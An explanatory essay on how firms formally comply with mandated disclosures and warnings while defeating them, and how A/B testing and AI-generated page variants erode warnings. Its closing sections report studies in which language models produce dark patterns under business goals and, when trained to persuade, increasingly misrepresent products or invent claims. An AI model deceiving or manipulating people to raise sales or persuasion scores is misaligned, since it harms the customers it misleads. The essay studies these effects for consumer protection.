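# How firms neutralize mandated disclosures and warnings, and whether AI transparency rules can withstand it

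## What is a mandated disclosure, and why would a firm want it to fail?

A mandated disclosure is information, a warning or a request for consent that the law requires a firm to show people. Lawmakers use it where one side knows much more than the other, as a lender knows more than a first-time borrower. They require the better-informed side to share information and leave the choice to the customer, rather than banning a product or fixing its price. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred such duties in the statutes of three American states, covering businesses including pawnshops, car-towing companies, dog breeders and restaurants. Laws on artificial intelligence now use the same tool. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be informed when they are dealing with a machine.

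Some disclosures give people a fact to compare. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968, for example, requires lenders to state a loan's annual percentage rate (APR), a single figure for the loan's yearly cost. Others warn of a danger, such as the lung cancer warning on a cigarette packet. Requests for consent ask permission before the firm acts. A familiar example is the cookie banner, which asks website visitors to let the site store tracking files on their devices.

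Firms usually design these disclosures themselves. Denmark's marketing law, for example, lets each trader decide how to reveal that a message is advertising, as long as an average member of the audience would find it clear. Firms therefore often control a disclosure's placement, meaning where, when and how prominently it appears. A firm neutralizes a disclosure when it uses that control to formally comply with the rule while removing most of the disclosure's effect on what people notice, understand or choose.

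### The chain from notice to market

A disclosure works only if people notice it, understand it and choose differently as a result, and if enough of them do so that firms find it worth improving their prices or products. The first three steps match the measures of success in the OECD's *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness* (2022), a review for consumer authorities: notice, comprehension and reaction. The last step would help even people who never read disclosures. If a bank cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to offer both the same terms, so a careful minority protects the rest. The law professor Willis points out in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* that this protection weakens when firms use personal data to work out who will shop around and set prices accordingly.

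Losses along the chain multiply. If half of a firm's customers notice a warning, half of those understand it and a fifth of those change their minds, the warning moves five customers in a hundred. In practice, the share who notice can be far smaller. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study by Bakos and colleagues in which roughly one person in a thousand scrolled through the standard terms of an online contract before agreeing to it. Those few spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. A firm that wants the message to fail needs to break only one link.

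### Why a broken chain can pay

Competition doesn't always stop firms from hiding charges. Economists have a good argument that it should, because if one hotel hides its parking charges, a rival can expose them, advertise an honest price and take the customers. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson worked out when this fails to happen. They use "shrouded attribute" to mean a product feature, such as a fee, that a firm hides although it could reveal it at almost no cost.

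Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 a night to supply. Guests do not think about parking, telephone calls or room service when they book, and they end up spending $20 on them. For simplicity, these extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80, because $80 and $20 together cover the cost. A rival, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and tells everyone about Hilton's trick. Guests who understand the message still book Hilton's $80 room, but they avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi instead of renting a car, which causes them $10 worth of inconvenience. Their night costs them $90 in total, $10 less than a night at Transparent, so Transparent gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing": education makes a customer less profitable to everyone, so no firm wants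 to educate customers, even if doing so is free.

Hidden charges can be profitable even if some guests know about them. Suppose avoiding a hotel's extras takes $10 worth of trouble. The hotel can charge $20 for the extras and sell them only to unaware guests, or charge $10 and sell them to everyone. The higher price earns more if over half of the guests are unaware. If 60% are, the room sells for $88, unaware guests pay $108, and aware guests pay $88 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras, for a total of $98. The hotel loses $20 in revenue for each guest whom a notice makes aware at the time of booking, so it has a motive to neutralize the disclosure. Rivals that rely on the same hidden charges have no reason to object.

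The model proves that firms can keep hiding costs even under strong competition, but it does not measure how often they do. Gabaix and Laibson offer the printer market as a likely case. Over a printer's life, ink cost about ten times as much as the printer itself, and only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought. Gabaix and Laibson also expect customers to learn about particular hidden fees while firms invent new ones.

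Bank of America ran into something like Transparent's problem in 2011. That September it announced that most customers who paid by debit card would owe $5 a month from early the next year. A new law had just cut the average fee banks collected from shops on each card payment from 44 cents to about 21 cents. Willis presents the monthly charge as a substitute for lost overdraft revenue, whereas Rothacker, in *Bank of America drops $5 debit card fee plan*, tied it to the cut in shop fees. Dash (2011), in the New York Times report *Banks Quietly Ramping Up Costs to Consumers*, put the industry's combined loss from overdrafts and shop fees at an estimated $12 billion a year.

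Bank of America's new $5 debit card fee was at least easy to see and avoid, unlike the overdraft charges that had caught customers unawares, as the Los Angeles Times editorial *Bank fees and the free market* (2011) pointed out. Customers revolted, and CNNMoney's *Bank of America axes $5 debit card fee* (2011) reports that the bank dropped the plan on 1 November, before anyone had paid the fee. Even so, account closures in the last quarter of 2011 were 20% higher than a year earlier, and the chief executive conceded to investors that the fee had had "some impact", according to Time.

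Willis's explanation of why customers left closely fits the hotel example. Customers who often overdrew left because they did not foresee the overdraft fees they would pay elsewhere, so an account with a monthly charge looked more expensive than it was. Customers who never overdrew left because "free" banking really was cheaper for them, since other people's overdraft fees paid for it.

Meanwhile, less visible charges went up. Dash reported that Bank of America had raised the monthly cost of its basic account from $8.95 to $12 earlier that year and now charged $5 to replace a lost card. ABC News' *After Debit Card Uproar, Banks Look to Sneaky Fees* (2011) cites Pew Charitable Trusts research that found the ten biggest banks listed 49 service fees on average and the median fee document ran to 111 pages.

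The Bank of America case is imperfect evidence. The bank was adding a charge without offering to scrap its overdraft fees, so customers were not choosing between an honest price and a hidden one. Despite enormous publicity, account closures were lower than in the last quarter of 2009. Customers could also avoid the $12 charge by keeping a minimum balance or having their pay deposited directly. And people sometimes accept a visible fee, as when almost 300,000 signed up for a simple TD Bank account at $2.99 a month. Still, the conspicuous $5 fee drew petitions and was withdrawn, while a less conspicuous increase of about $3 stayed in place.

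### How a firm finds the version that sells

A firm that wants to weaken a disclosure needs to find out which layouts do so. It usually runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a page, called variants. The firm then typically compares the variants' conversion rates, the share of users who do what it wants, such as buying or consenting.

Suppose a hotel website must disclose a cleaning fee. It shows 10,000 visitors variant A, with the fee beside the "book" button, and another 10,000 variant B, with the fee behind a link marked "price details". In the first group 400 people book (4.0%), and in the second 460 do (4.6%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 25 such tests, so the firm keeps B. With a million visitors a year and a profit of $30 per booking, the firm makes $180,000 more a year with B than with A.

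That result doesn't show why B did better. A may have looked cluttered, or 60 people in the second group may never have seen the fee. Either would raise B's conversion rate relative to A's. The OECD points out that firms can also use this method to make disclosures clearer when they benefit from clarity, for instance when they offer better terms than their rivals.

### Disclosures that fail without any help

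Firms are not to blame for every disclosure that does nothing. People who face too much information at once skim it or fall back on rules of thumb. They also pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly, and the OECD gives cookie banners as an example of this habituation. A rule-maker considers one notice at a time, but a shopper on an online platform may meet privacy terms, paid rankings, delivery costs, sales conditions and safety warnings in a single purchase.

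A disclosure can even backfire. Mail-in rebates are refunds that buyers claim by post after a purchase. About four-fifths of the money goes unclaimed, and several scholars had proposed that sellers publish how few buyers claim. Mercer and Taha (2015), in *Unintended Consequences*, tested the idea on 549 American consumers, who chose between a slightly better Panasonic DVD player at $169.99 and a Sony at $179.99 with a $40 mail-in rebate. Some participants saw a note in the Sony advertisement that only about 30% of buyers redeem such rebates. Others saw a warning that people overestimate their chances of redeeming them because they forget, procrastinate or lose the paperwork, and some saw both. Mercer and Taha also measured optimism as the difference, in percentage points, between how likely participants thought they were to redeem the rebate and how likely they thought other buyers were.

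| What the Sony advertisement offered | Chose the Sony | Optimism score |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, no rebate | 25% | – |
| $40 off at once | 65% | – |
| Rebate, no disclosure | 46% | 23 |
| Rebate and the 30% redemption rate | 55% | 39 |
| Rebate and the warning about overoptimism | 59% | 31 |
| Rebate and both disclosures | 72% | 37 |
| Rebate and a notice that the player was refurbished | 21% | – |

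Each disclosure made the rebate offer more popular. Inattention does not explain this, since the notice about refurbishment, in the same type and the same spot, drove people away. Mercer and Taha suggest that most people think they are better than average, so they assume information about the average buyer does not apply to them. Mercer and Taha also mention reactance, the tendency to want something more when a warning seems to threaten one's freedom to choose it. Any extra line about the rebate may also have drawn attention to the $40. Participants made hypothetical choices about one pair of products, so the effect may be a different size in a shop. Still, the disclosures failed at the last step an individual takes, choosing differently, even though no firm had tampered with the text.

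A disclosure can fail because a firm defeated it or because it was never going to work. Comparing the firm's version with a neutral reference version designed by a regulator or auditor shows which. If the reference version turns 10 customers in 100 away from a costly option and the firm's version turns away one, the firm's design accounts for the difference of nine. If neither version turns anyone away, the rule is at fault.

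### Is the technique worth saving?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that when a disclosure fails, the fault nearly always lies with the rule. They cite a study in which 90% of consumers misunderstood how the APR relates to the interest rate a lender quotes, three decades after the Truth in Lending Act. They also cite researchers who examined conversations between doctors and patients and judged only 9% of decisions to be fully informed. Even patients who have just had far more instruction than a clinic can normally offer answer only a third to a half of simple questions correctly. When one software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence terms, it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone claimed it.

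They hold that this failure is inherent because disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, firms assemble and deliver them, and readers want, understand and use them. Most people, they argue, do not want to make every decision carefully and have good reason not to. More notices make things worse because they compete with one another and because a cheap disclosure rule can displace a better law. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The pair offer no single replacement. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they tell policymakers to decide which problems need regulation, and then what kind would help.

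In *TMI?*, a review of their book, the law professor Bubb (2015) accepts most of this criticism for disclosures that try to instruct, but replies that some disclosures work through quick, intuitive reactions. When Starbucks began to post calorie counts, the calories in an average purchase fell by 6%, although surveys found no significant gain in customers' knowledge of the counts. A study of Canada's picture warnings on cigarettes estimated that they cut the share of people who smoke by 12% to 20%. Disclosures may therefore sometimes work without understanding, the second link in the chain.

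Bubb acknowledges a drawback to that defence. A picture that works on emotion steers people instead of informing them, so the regulator must be confident about what is good for them. In the survey data he re-examined, only 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking. For the others, a frightening image would make their beliefs less accurate or fail to improve them. He still thinks the case for steering smokers is strong, and he recommends testing each disclosure rather than trusting or abandoning the whole technique.

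The evidence supports Bubb's view that disclosure can sometimes work, but also Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that long documents requiring study fail. However, a regulator's trial tests a message before the firms that must deliver it have had time to respond. Willis argues that scholars blame the limits of the human mind for disclosure's failures and overlook firms' responses. She identifies five, including hiding the notice and offering customers an easier basis for their decision.

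## How can a firm obey a disclosure rule and still defeat it?

The five methods Willis identifies extend well beyond the notice itself. Firms can seek out the people and moments least open to a disclosure, arrange its physical setting so that few people take it in, and use sales talk and branding to shape how people read it. They can also change the product so that the disclosure reveals less about it, or offer customers an easier basis for deciding. Willis built this list from court cases, trade reports and other researchers' experiments. It covers what firms can do, not how often they do it, and the evidence is much better for some methods than for others.

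### Finding people the warning will not stop

In the late twentieth century, American mortgage sellers mailed out "live checks", which became loans at exorbitant interest rates when cashed. Willis, drawing on testimony that the Massachusetts attorney general's office gave Congress in 2004, explains that the sellers also used the checks to find future customers. Anyone who cashed one had shown little interest in loan terms, and so was a good prospect for an overpriced mortgage.

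Once a seller has picked customers who are unlikely to change their choice because of a mortgage disclosure, its wording hardly matters. Suppose a warning puts off half of all careful borrowers and one in twenty careless ones, and that the public contains equal numbers of each. A lender that offers the loan to everyone loses about 28 borrowers in 100 to the warning, while one that offers it only to careless people loses 5. A regulator who tested the warning on a random sample of the public would still conclude that it worked well. Careful customers also can't discipline the second lender by turning down its loans, because it never offers them any.

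Phones and computers let firms target moments as well as people. In 2013 the advertising company MediaBrix offered to show adverts just after a player succeeded or failed in an online game. The agency PHD Media published research on when American women feel least attractive, which included Monday mornings, and suggested that beauty brands use those hours. Willis connects such targeting to experiments in which people in a good mood paid less attention to risks, and writes that a good mood could make a risk disclosure ineffective. *Informing Users* (2022), a study of notifications about sharing personal information, also found that positive emotions may lead people to disregard important information. This evidence is indirect, since Willis cites no test of a real disclosure shown to a player who had just won.

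### Moving the notice out of the way

A disclosure fails at the first step if few people see it. A firm can bury a paper notice in a stack of other documents or put an online one below the first screen. *Ting v. AT&T* revealed that AT&T had used market testing to design its mailing about a new contract term so that most customers would not open it or would not read past the cover letter.

Putting terms and conditions behind a link can greatly reduce how many people read them. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a Behavioural Insights Team review for the British government, describes an online experiment that Elshout and colleagues ran with 9,953 people on mock shopping websites. When the terms were behind a link, 9.4% of visitors opened them. When visitors had to scroll through the terms, 77.9% reported that they had at least scanned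 them. The first figure counts clicks and the second is self-reported, so part of the gap is probably exaggeration. Telling visitors that the terms took less than five minutes to read raised the share who opened them to 19.8%, which was also measured by clicks.

So a firm can double the readership of its terms by adding one sentence, but it has a reason not to. The Behavioural Insights Team points out that making people scroll through terms slows them down and may lower the conversion rate. Firms may even prefer to hide a notice that is meant to reassure. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) summarizes research by Brough and colleagues, who found that privacy notices can make customers feel more vulnerable and less willing to buy, much as bulletproof glass in a house makes a visitor wonder whether the neighbourhood is safe.

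A firm can also weaken a notice that everyone has seen by adding a delay after it. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid and colleagues showed people a simple privacy notice just before a choice about revealing personal information, and the notice made them more protective of it. When the researchers inserted a 15-second wait between the notice and the page with the choice, the protective effect disappeared, although the risk was the same. In his dissertation, *Uninformed Consent* (2018), Adjerid writes that such changes "entirely thwarted" the notice. People had read the notice, so the failure came between understanding it and choosing. A user would have no reason to suspect the delay, since it looks like a slow page.

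The delay result comes from one experiment by one team, and other evidence on timing is mixed. In her doctoral thesis, *The Principle of Transparency as a Design Goal*, Masotina tested a delay before the notice, between a user's action on a website and the cookie notice that followed. Across two experiments with 132 and 128 participants, the delay affected whether people could tell why the notice had appeared, but not whether they accepted it. Because this is a different test, it neither confirms nor refutes Adjerid's result. The Behavioural Insights Team also cites a study by Ben-Shahar and Chilton in which a well-timed warning left behaviour unchanged.

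### Shaping what people look for

Willis quotes a former loan broker on how salespeople use small talk. A customer mentions that the loan is for a daughter's bedroom, the salesperson asks what colour it will be, and the customer says purple. The salesperson then keeps returning to the lovely purple room, and the customer gradually forgets that the aim is a loan on good terms.

*Ineffective in Any Form* (Stark, Choplin and LeBoeuf, 2013) tested how a spoken claim affects the way people read mortgage forms. In three experiments, undergraduates imagined taking out an adjustable-rate mortgage. The experimenter told half of them that the interest rate was 3.875% and the other half that the monthly payment was $1,960, without mentioning that these figures applied only at first. The students then read the loan forms in front of an eye tracker, knowing they would earn a dollar for every loan term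 they remembered. The researchers wanted to know whether students would look only at the figure they had heard or also at the parts of the forms that revealed the later increases.

In the first experiment, 50 students read the forms in use before 2010, and 31% looked only for confirmation. In the second, 48 students read a form that the US housing department had redesigned to make rate increases plain, and the share fell to 19%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the third, 42 students read the redesigned form while the experimenter tried to chat with them on six prepared topics, and the share rose to 45%.

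| With the redesigned form | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Looked only for confirmation | 19% | 45% |
| Recalled the initial interest rate | 75% | 33% |
| Recalled the highest possible interest rate | 38% | 12% |
| Recalled the initial monthly payment | 19% | 17% |
| Recalled the highest possible monthly payment | 19% | 5% |
| Negative comments about the loan | 33 of 52 | 13 of 45 |

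Students noticed and understood less when there was conversation, and the loss was larger than the gain from the redesign. But Stark and colleagues compared separate experiments instead of randomly assigning students to talk or silence within one. The groups were also small, and most of the change came from the students who had heard the interest rate. Among them, the number who looked only for confirmation rose from 1 of 24 to 8 of 19, compared with a rise from 8 of 23 to 10 of 21 among those who had heard the monthly payment. Students' ratings of the loan on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly across the three experiments. No student was choosing between real loans, so the study cannot show that talk leads people to borrow on worse terms.

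The set-up resembles real life. Stark, a former real estate lawyer, said in a 2013 DePaul University press release, *Many consumers still not reading mortgage fine print*, that such distractions routinely occur when borrowers meet to sign. The Psychonomic Society reports in *Mortgage disclosures* that a highly financially literate person needs about three hours to get through the forms, and that the lender or broker is usually in the room.

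Branding can make people take in less of a required warning. Willis cites a 2012 study by Catlin, Pechmann and Brass, which found that people noticed and understood less of a non-prescription drug's contraindications (the circumstances in which a person should not take it) when the package carried a brand name. American law requires a standard "Drug Facts" panel on these medicines, but a firm can put a brand name elsewhere on the package without changing the panel. This is a single study, so it is better evidence that a brand name can interfere than of how much harm it does. Catlin and Brass reviewed the research in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (2018) and concluded that the panel itself works poorly when readers have to combine several pieces of information.

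The look of a website has a similar influence. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein's *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* describes an experiment in which people answered intrusive questions on one of two sites. They admitted to more on an amateurish page with the banner "How Bad R U" than on a formal one, although other people judged the formal site to be much safer. The effect shrank when the experimenters, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, first got people thinking about privacy. An early enough warning can therefore counter a misleading setting, but the firm usually decides what people see first.

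In another experiment, Adjerid and colleagues found that people's reaction to a privacy notice depended on whether its protections looked good or bad by comparison, even when the actual risk stayed the same. A firm that wants more data could therefore make ordinary protections look generous by presenting them as an improvement.

### Changing the product

A disclosure can be accurate, prominent and well understood and still leave the customer misinformed if the firm has moved important terms outside what the disclosure covers. Lenders have done this by shifting part of a loan's cost into fees that the APR leaves out.

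Firms can also make the product too complicated to disclose well. Willis's example is prepaid debit cards, which issuers sell under dozens of different pricing structures. If two cards each have a single monthly fee, a customer only has to compare two numbers. If each card instead has ten fees for particular events, such as declined payments or balance enquiries, the customer also has to guess how often each event will happen. The fee table may list everything correctly, but few people can work out a yearly cost from it, and a clearer table only partly solves this problem of understanding. Willis argues that firms rarely have a reason to simplify a confusing product, though she does not claim that every such product is a deliberate trap.

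Firms can also use the purchase process to defeat a disclosure by presenting it when acting on it is awkward. When Willis wrote, phone users often had to choose and download an app before they could learn what personal data it would collect. By then many had made up their minds, and they clicked through the screen without thinking. At an understaffed car-rental counter, customers can read the contract, but only while a line of impatient people waits behind them.

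Firms respond to direct regulation of products in much the same way. Payday lenders, who make small, short-term loans at very high prices, have escaped legal definitions by making loans slightly larger or longer than the rule covers, or by no longer requiring a post-dated cheque. One lender facing a court challenge in Ohio told shareholders that if it lost, it would have to change its loan there, not that it would stop lending. Shailesh Mehta, who once ran the credit card company Providian, described bankers' attitude as "Tell me the rules, and then I'll outsmart you all."

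### Offering an easier way to decide

Willis thinks supplying a shortcut may be a firm's most powerful way to defeat a disclosure rule, because a shortcut takes less time and effort to use than a disclosure.

American food packages must carry a "nutrition facts" table listing calories, fat, sugar and so on. After the table appeared, manufacturers began to put their own nutrition claims on the front of the package, where shoppers look first. The most notorious was "Smart Choices", a checkmark for supposedly healthier products. It appeared on Fudgsicles, a chocolate ice pop, and Froot Loops, a sugary breakfast cereal. The New York Times covered the cereal's checkmark in September 2009 under the headline "For Your Health, Froot Loops". Roberto and colleagues later found that more than 60% of the products with the mark did not qualify as healthy under standard nutritional criteria.

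The nutrition table stayed on the box, complete and correct. But a shopper who has seen a tick has less reason to turn the box around, so the mandated disclosure fails because it goes unread. In 1999, Roe, Levy and Derby found in experiments by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that front-of-package health claims divert people from the information the law requires. Together with Roberto's check, this makes a good case that the mark misled people. Neither result shows how many shoppers Smart Choices kept from reading the table.

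Sometimes a disclosure's title misleads people about its contents. In a 2012 telephone survey of 1,503 American adults that Turow presented, 54% believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies without permission. Only 29% knew that this was false, and 17% did not know. Acquisti and colleagues cite another survey in which 62% made the same mistake. A firm may state in its privacy policy that it shares everything, but people see the title, feel protected and don't read the policy. They have good reason not to, since the Behavioural Insights Team cites an estimate that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visit.

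### What a rule on wording or type size can reach

Rules on wording and type size work best against physical hiding, because they can require large type, strong contrast and a position next to the price. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2013 guide to online advertising disclosures runs to 53 pages and covers font size and colour, though it begins by stating that there is no set formula. Such rules could also prevent a misleading title by banning the words "privacy policy" from a document that permits data sharing. They do nothing about a 15-second delay or a chatty broker, because neither changes the notice itself. A regulator would need a separate rule on timing, or on what staff may do while a customer reads.

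The other methods work almost entirely outside the notice. Rewording a notice cannot stop a lender from seeking out people who ignore notices. A fixed text cannot cover fees that firms invent later, and a standard panel does not cover the brand name or the tick on the front of the box. Willis says that regulators control the format of the information but not the frame in which people receive it.

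American regulators have broader powers, because the law also bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in general terms. Willis gives several reasons why these powers help less than one might expect. Enforcement depends largely on complaints, which come mostly from better-off and better-educated customers. Courts and agencies tend to turn broad standards into narrow rules, which firms then design around. Constitutional protection for commercial speech also shields most marketing.

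In *Performance-Based Remedies* (2017), Willis argues that even a firm that has already broken the law can go on deceiving people while meticulously following an agency order that dictates its website and disclosures in great detail. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension*, she similarly expects firms to outmanoeuvre the laboratory-tested forms of the bureau, the US agency for financial products, once marketing begins. The mortgage experiment is a small illustration, since the redesigned form worked best in a quiet room.

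A rule against deliberate sabotage would also miss much of this. A car-rental company that puts one clerk on a busy counter may just be saving on wages, but the customer still signs without reading.

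## How does routine testing weaken a warning even if nobody intends it?

Each ordinary A/B test a firm runs can weaken a warning by accident, just as the car-rental company weakens its disclosure when it saves on clerks. A warning that works lowers the conversion rate, so a team that always keeps the variant that converts best will tend to keep variants in which the warning has little effect.

Suppose a team tests photographs and button colours on a page that must carry a health warning. A large photograph pushes the warning below the first screen, and a bright button draws the eye away from it. Both variants sell better, and the team concludes, without having looked at the warning, that customers like large photographs and bright buttons.

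### How much of the warning survives

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose 10% of visitors buy a product when its page has no warning, and 8% buy when the page shows the reference version. The firm's team designs variants that all comply with the law, but some happen to weaken the warning and others strengthen it. Assume the variants' true conversion rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 8%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variants then convert between 7.3% and 8.7% of visitors.

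A variant picked at random would have a conversion rate of 8% on average, but the firm picks the best of twenty, which is usually well above average. One normal draw in twenty lies more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of twenty tends to lie about that far out or farther. A University of Washington table gives the expected maximum as 1.867 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points and adding the 8% average gives a conversion rate of 9.3%. The warning used to turn away two visitors in a hundred and now turns away 0.7, so it has lost 65% of its effect.

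| Variants tested | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Conversion rate of the best | Warning's effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0% | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.8% | 41% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3% | 65% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.8% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.3% | all |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several good approximations of the expected maximum, which has no simple exact formula, and shows that it grows more and more slowly as draws are added. Most of the damage therefore comes early. Five variants remove two-fifths of the warning's effect. At about 280 variants, the expected best reaches 10% and matches a page without the warning. Beyond that, the page with the warning sells more. Warnings can increase sales, as when rebate warnings made rebates more popular, but the bottom row of the table is the least reliable because it depends on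 very rare variants.

### Measurement error barely helps

A firm can only estimate a variant's true conversion rate from the visitors it happened to get. With 20,000 visitors per variant and a true rate of 8%, chance moves the measured rate by about 0.19 points (the square root of 0.08 × 0.92 / 20,000). The measured rates vary slightly more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of 0.73 points, so part of the winner's lead is luck. On average, the winner's true rate is 9.26%, instead of the 9.31% the firm would get without measurement error. The error reduces the firm's gain by about 4%, and the warning still loses 63% of its effect. A smaller firm with 2,000 visitors per variant would still reach about 9.0% and remove half the effect.

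Statisticians call the tendency to overestimate a test's winning variant the "winner's curse". *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) warns that it can lead companies to declare useless ideas winners. But it does little to protect a warning from being weakened by testing. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a firm that overestimates the best variant loses nothing by choosing it if it really is the best.

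Firms run enough tests for this to happen. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) describes internet firms running thousands of experiments a day, often with many variants and mostly to optimize something. Douglas Bowman, once a leading visual designer at Google, complained in 2009 that a team there was testing 41 shades of blue.

### Where the calculation fails

In the example, variants differ only in how well the warning works, but real pages also differ in their photographs, prices and descriptions. If the warning accounts for half of the variance in conversion rates, the best of 20 variants still has a conversion rate of 9.3%, but the warning loses about 33% of its effect instead of 65%. If the warning accounts for a tenth of the variance, it loses about 7% of its effect.

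The standard deviation of 0.7 points is also an assumption. A rule that fixes the warning's words, size and position leaves less room for variants to differ. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, choosing the best of 20 variants removes only 19% of the warning's effect.

The result of a test also depends on what the firm counts. If it subtracts refunds and lost customers from its sales, a page that misleads people may no longer score best. In early 2020 Google redesigned the labels on its search advertisements in a way that made them harder to tell from ordinary results, then withdrew the change after a public backlash. Testing also strengthens a disclosure that helps sales.

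### What bolder designs can do

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) shows more clearly how far apart real variants can be. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. In the paper's first experiment, 1,963 Americans answered questions about privacy, and the researchers then offered them an identity-theft protection plan that would start free and later charge a monthly fee.

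The control group could accept or decline on one screen, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, and 25.8% accepted. Its first screen offered "accept and continue (recommended)" or "other options", and people who wanted to refuse had to click through and choose a sentence saying they did not want to protect their data. A third group faced the same obstacles, followed by screens about identity theft that nobody could skip for ten seconds and a confusingly worded final question, and 41.9% accepted. Charging $8.99 a month instead of $2.99 made no significant difference.

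Only the aggressive version made people angry. A firm that counts just sign-ups would choose it, but one that also tracks complaints would probably choose the mild version, which still more than doubled sign-ups. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to the mild version.

In a second experiment with nearly 4,000 people, the researchers tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal harder to reach worked best. Hiding information is the tactic most like weakening a disclosure.

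Luguri and Strahilevitz built their pages to manipulate people, so the results don't show how much neutral variants would differ. The participants were also answering a survey and never paid for the plan. But the gaps of 14 and 16 points between the groups are far larger than the 0.7-point spread in the example, so a team that tries bolder ideas can find much larger differences.

### A different page for each visitor

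A firm can also use software that learns which variant sells best to each kind of visitor and shows them that one. Suppose that, on top of the differences in the example, each variant does better or worse with particular kinds of visitor, again with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best single page for everyone still reaches 9.3%, but choosing the best of 20 for each kind of visitor reaches 9.85%. The warning then loses 92% of its effect instead of 65%.

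Personalization needs more data. A firm needs four million visitors to test 20 variants on ten kinds of visitor, with 20,000 people for each combination. Personalization also makes the result harder to check, because an inspector who opens the site sees only the version meant for that kind of visitor.

A chatbot can go further by raising a warning in conversation and then getting the customer to disregard it, as the mortgage broker did with the purple bedroom. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools to protect people who talk to chatbots, notes that language models can generate manipulation on the spot and tailor it to the user. It also cites evidence that people who recognize manipulation still report being influenced by it.

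### When AI writes the variants

Human designers might produce 20 variants of a page, while a language model can produce 1,000 at little cost. The number of visitors then limits testing, because showing each of 1,000 variants to 20,000 people takes 20 million visitors. With 2,000 people per variant, the firm needs only two million, and the winning variant can still be expected to remove about 86% of the warning's effect.

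Simulated shoppers could further reduce the number of visitors a firm needs for testing. An ordinary A/B test takes several weeks to collect data, according to *GrowthHacker* (2025). *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a system in which language models act as shoppers and click through live web pages. With 500 simulated shoppers on each of two designs, the reduced design produced modestly but significantly more purchases. A firm could use such a system to discard weak variants before any customer sees them. Even if simulated results correlated at only 0.5 with real behaviour, picking the best of 1,000 variants by simulation would remove about 57% of the warning's effect.

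The models' designs may also be skewed from the start. Chen, Shen and colleagues (*Deception at Scale*, 2025) asked four language models to build 15 common parts of a shopping website, such as a search panel or a membership form. Human designers checked all 1,080 results for dark patterns and found at least one in 55.8% of them.

| Instructions added to the request | Components with a dark pattern |
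|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Seven rules for usable design | 46.7% |
| Nine business goals, including maximum sales and conversion rate | 68.3% |

None of the nine goals mentioned deception, so a manager who wrote them could have meant no harm. Required information was also often missing. Two-thirds of the membership forms that collected personal data had no privacy policy. The team then tested revised instructions on six kinds of component with two of the models. A list of human values, including informed consent, reduced the share of components with dark patterns from 54.2% to 38.9%, but the differences between the instructions were not statistically significant.

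The 55.8% figure is broad enough to include bright buttons that the models explained as a way to create urgency, which few courts would treat as deception. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the designs changed what shoppers did, and newer models have since replaced the four they used. The increase under business goals is still a fair comparison because the labelling rules were the same for every request.

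*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for real electronics, using the pitches that simulated customers preferred. After training, Llama beat its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with one training method and to 2.60% with another, although it was instructed to stay truthful. Real people also preferred Llama's trained pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but barely sold more, so misrepresentation did not always win customers. The increases in misrepresentation were small in absolute terms and came from a single round of training.

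Longer training with a more direct reward had a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to argue as prosecutors in historical London trials from a fixed list of evidence, rewarding them for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, the models' invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six within 100 training steps.

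Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training favoured whatever worked and was easy to find. The models also became worse at recognizing, when asked, that claims they had invented were false, so at least some of the falsehoods were errors and not deliberate lies. The best remedy combined guidance on honest strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. Both studies concern false claims, not weakened warnings, but a reward that counts only sales also favours weakening a warning that lowers sales.

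AI may also limit how much testing weakens a warning, by making pages more alike and leaving less to select from. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) raises the concern that tools for building a website from a plain description lead people without design training to accept similar default pages. If these tools halved the spread in the example to 0.35 points, the best of 20 versions would remove only 33% of the warning's effect. But if the default pages were also less effective as warnings than the reference version, and sold at 8.5% on average, the loss would be 58%.

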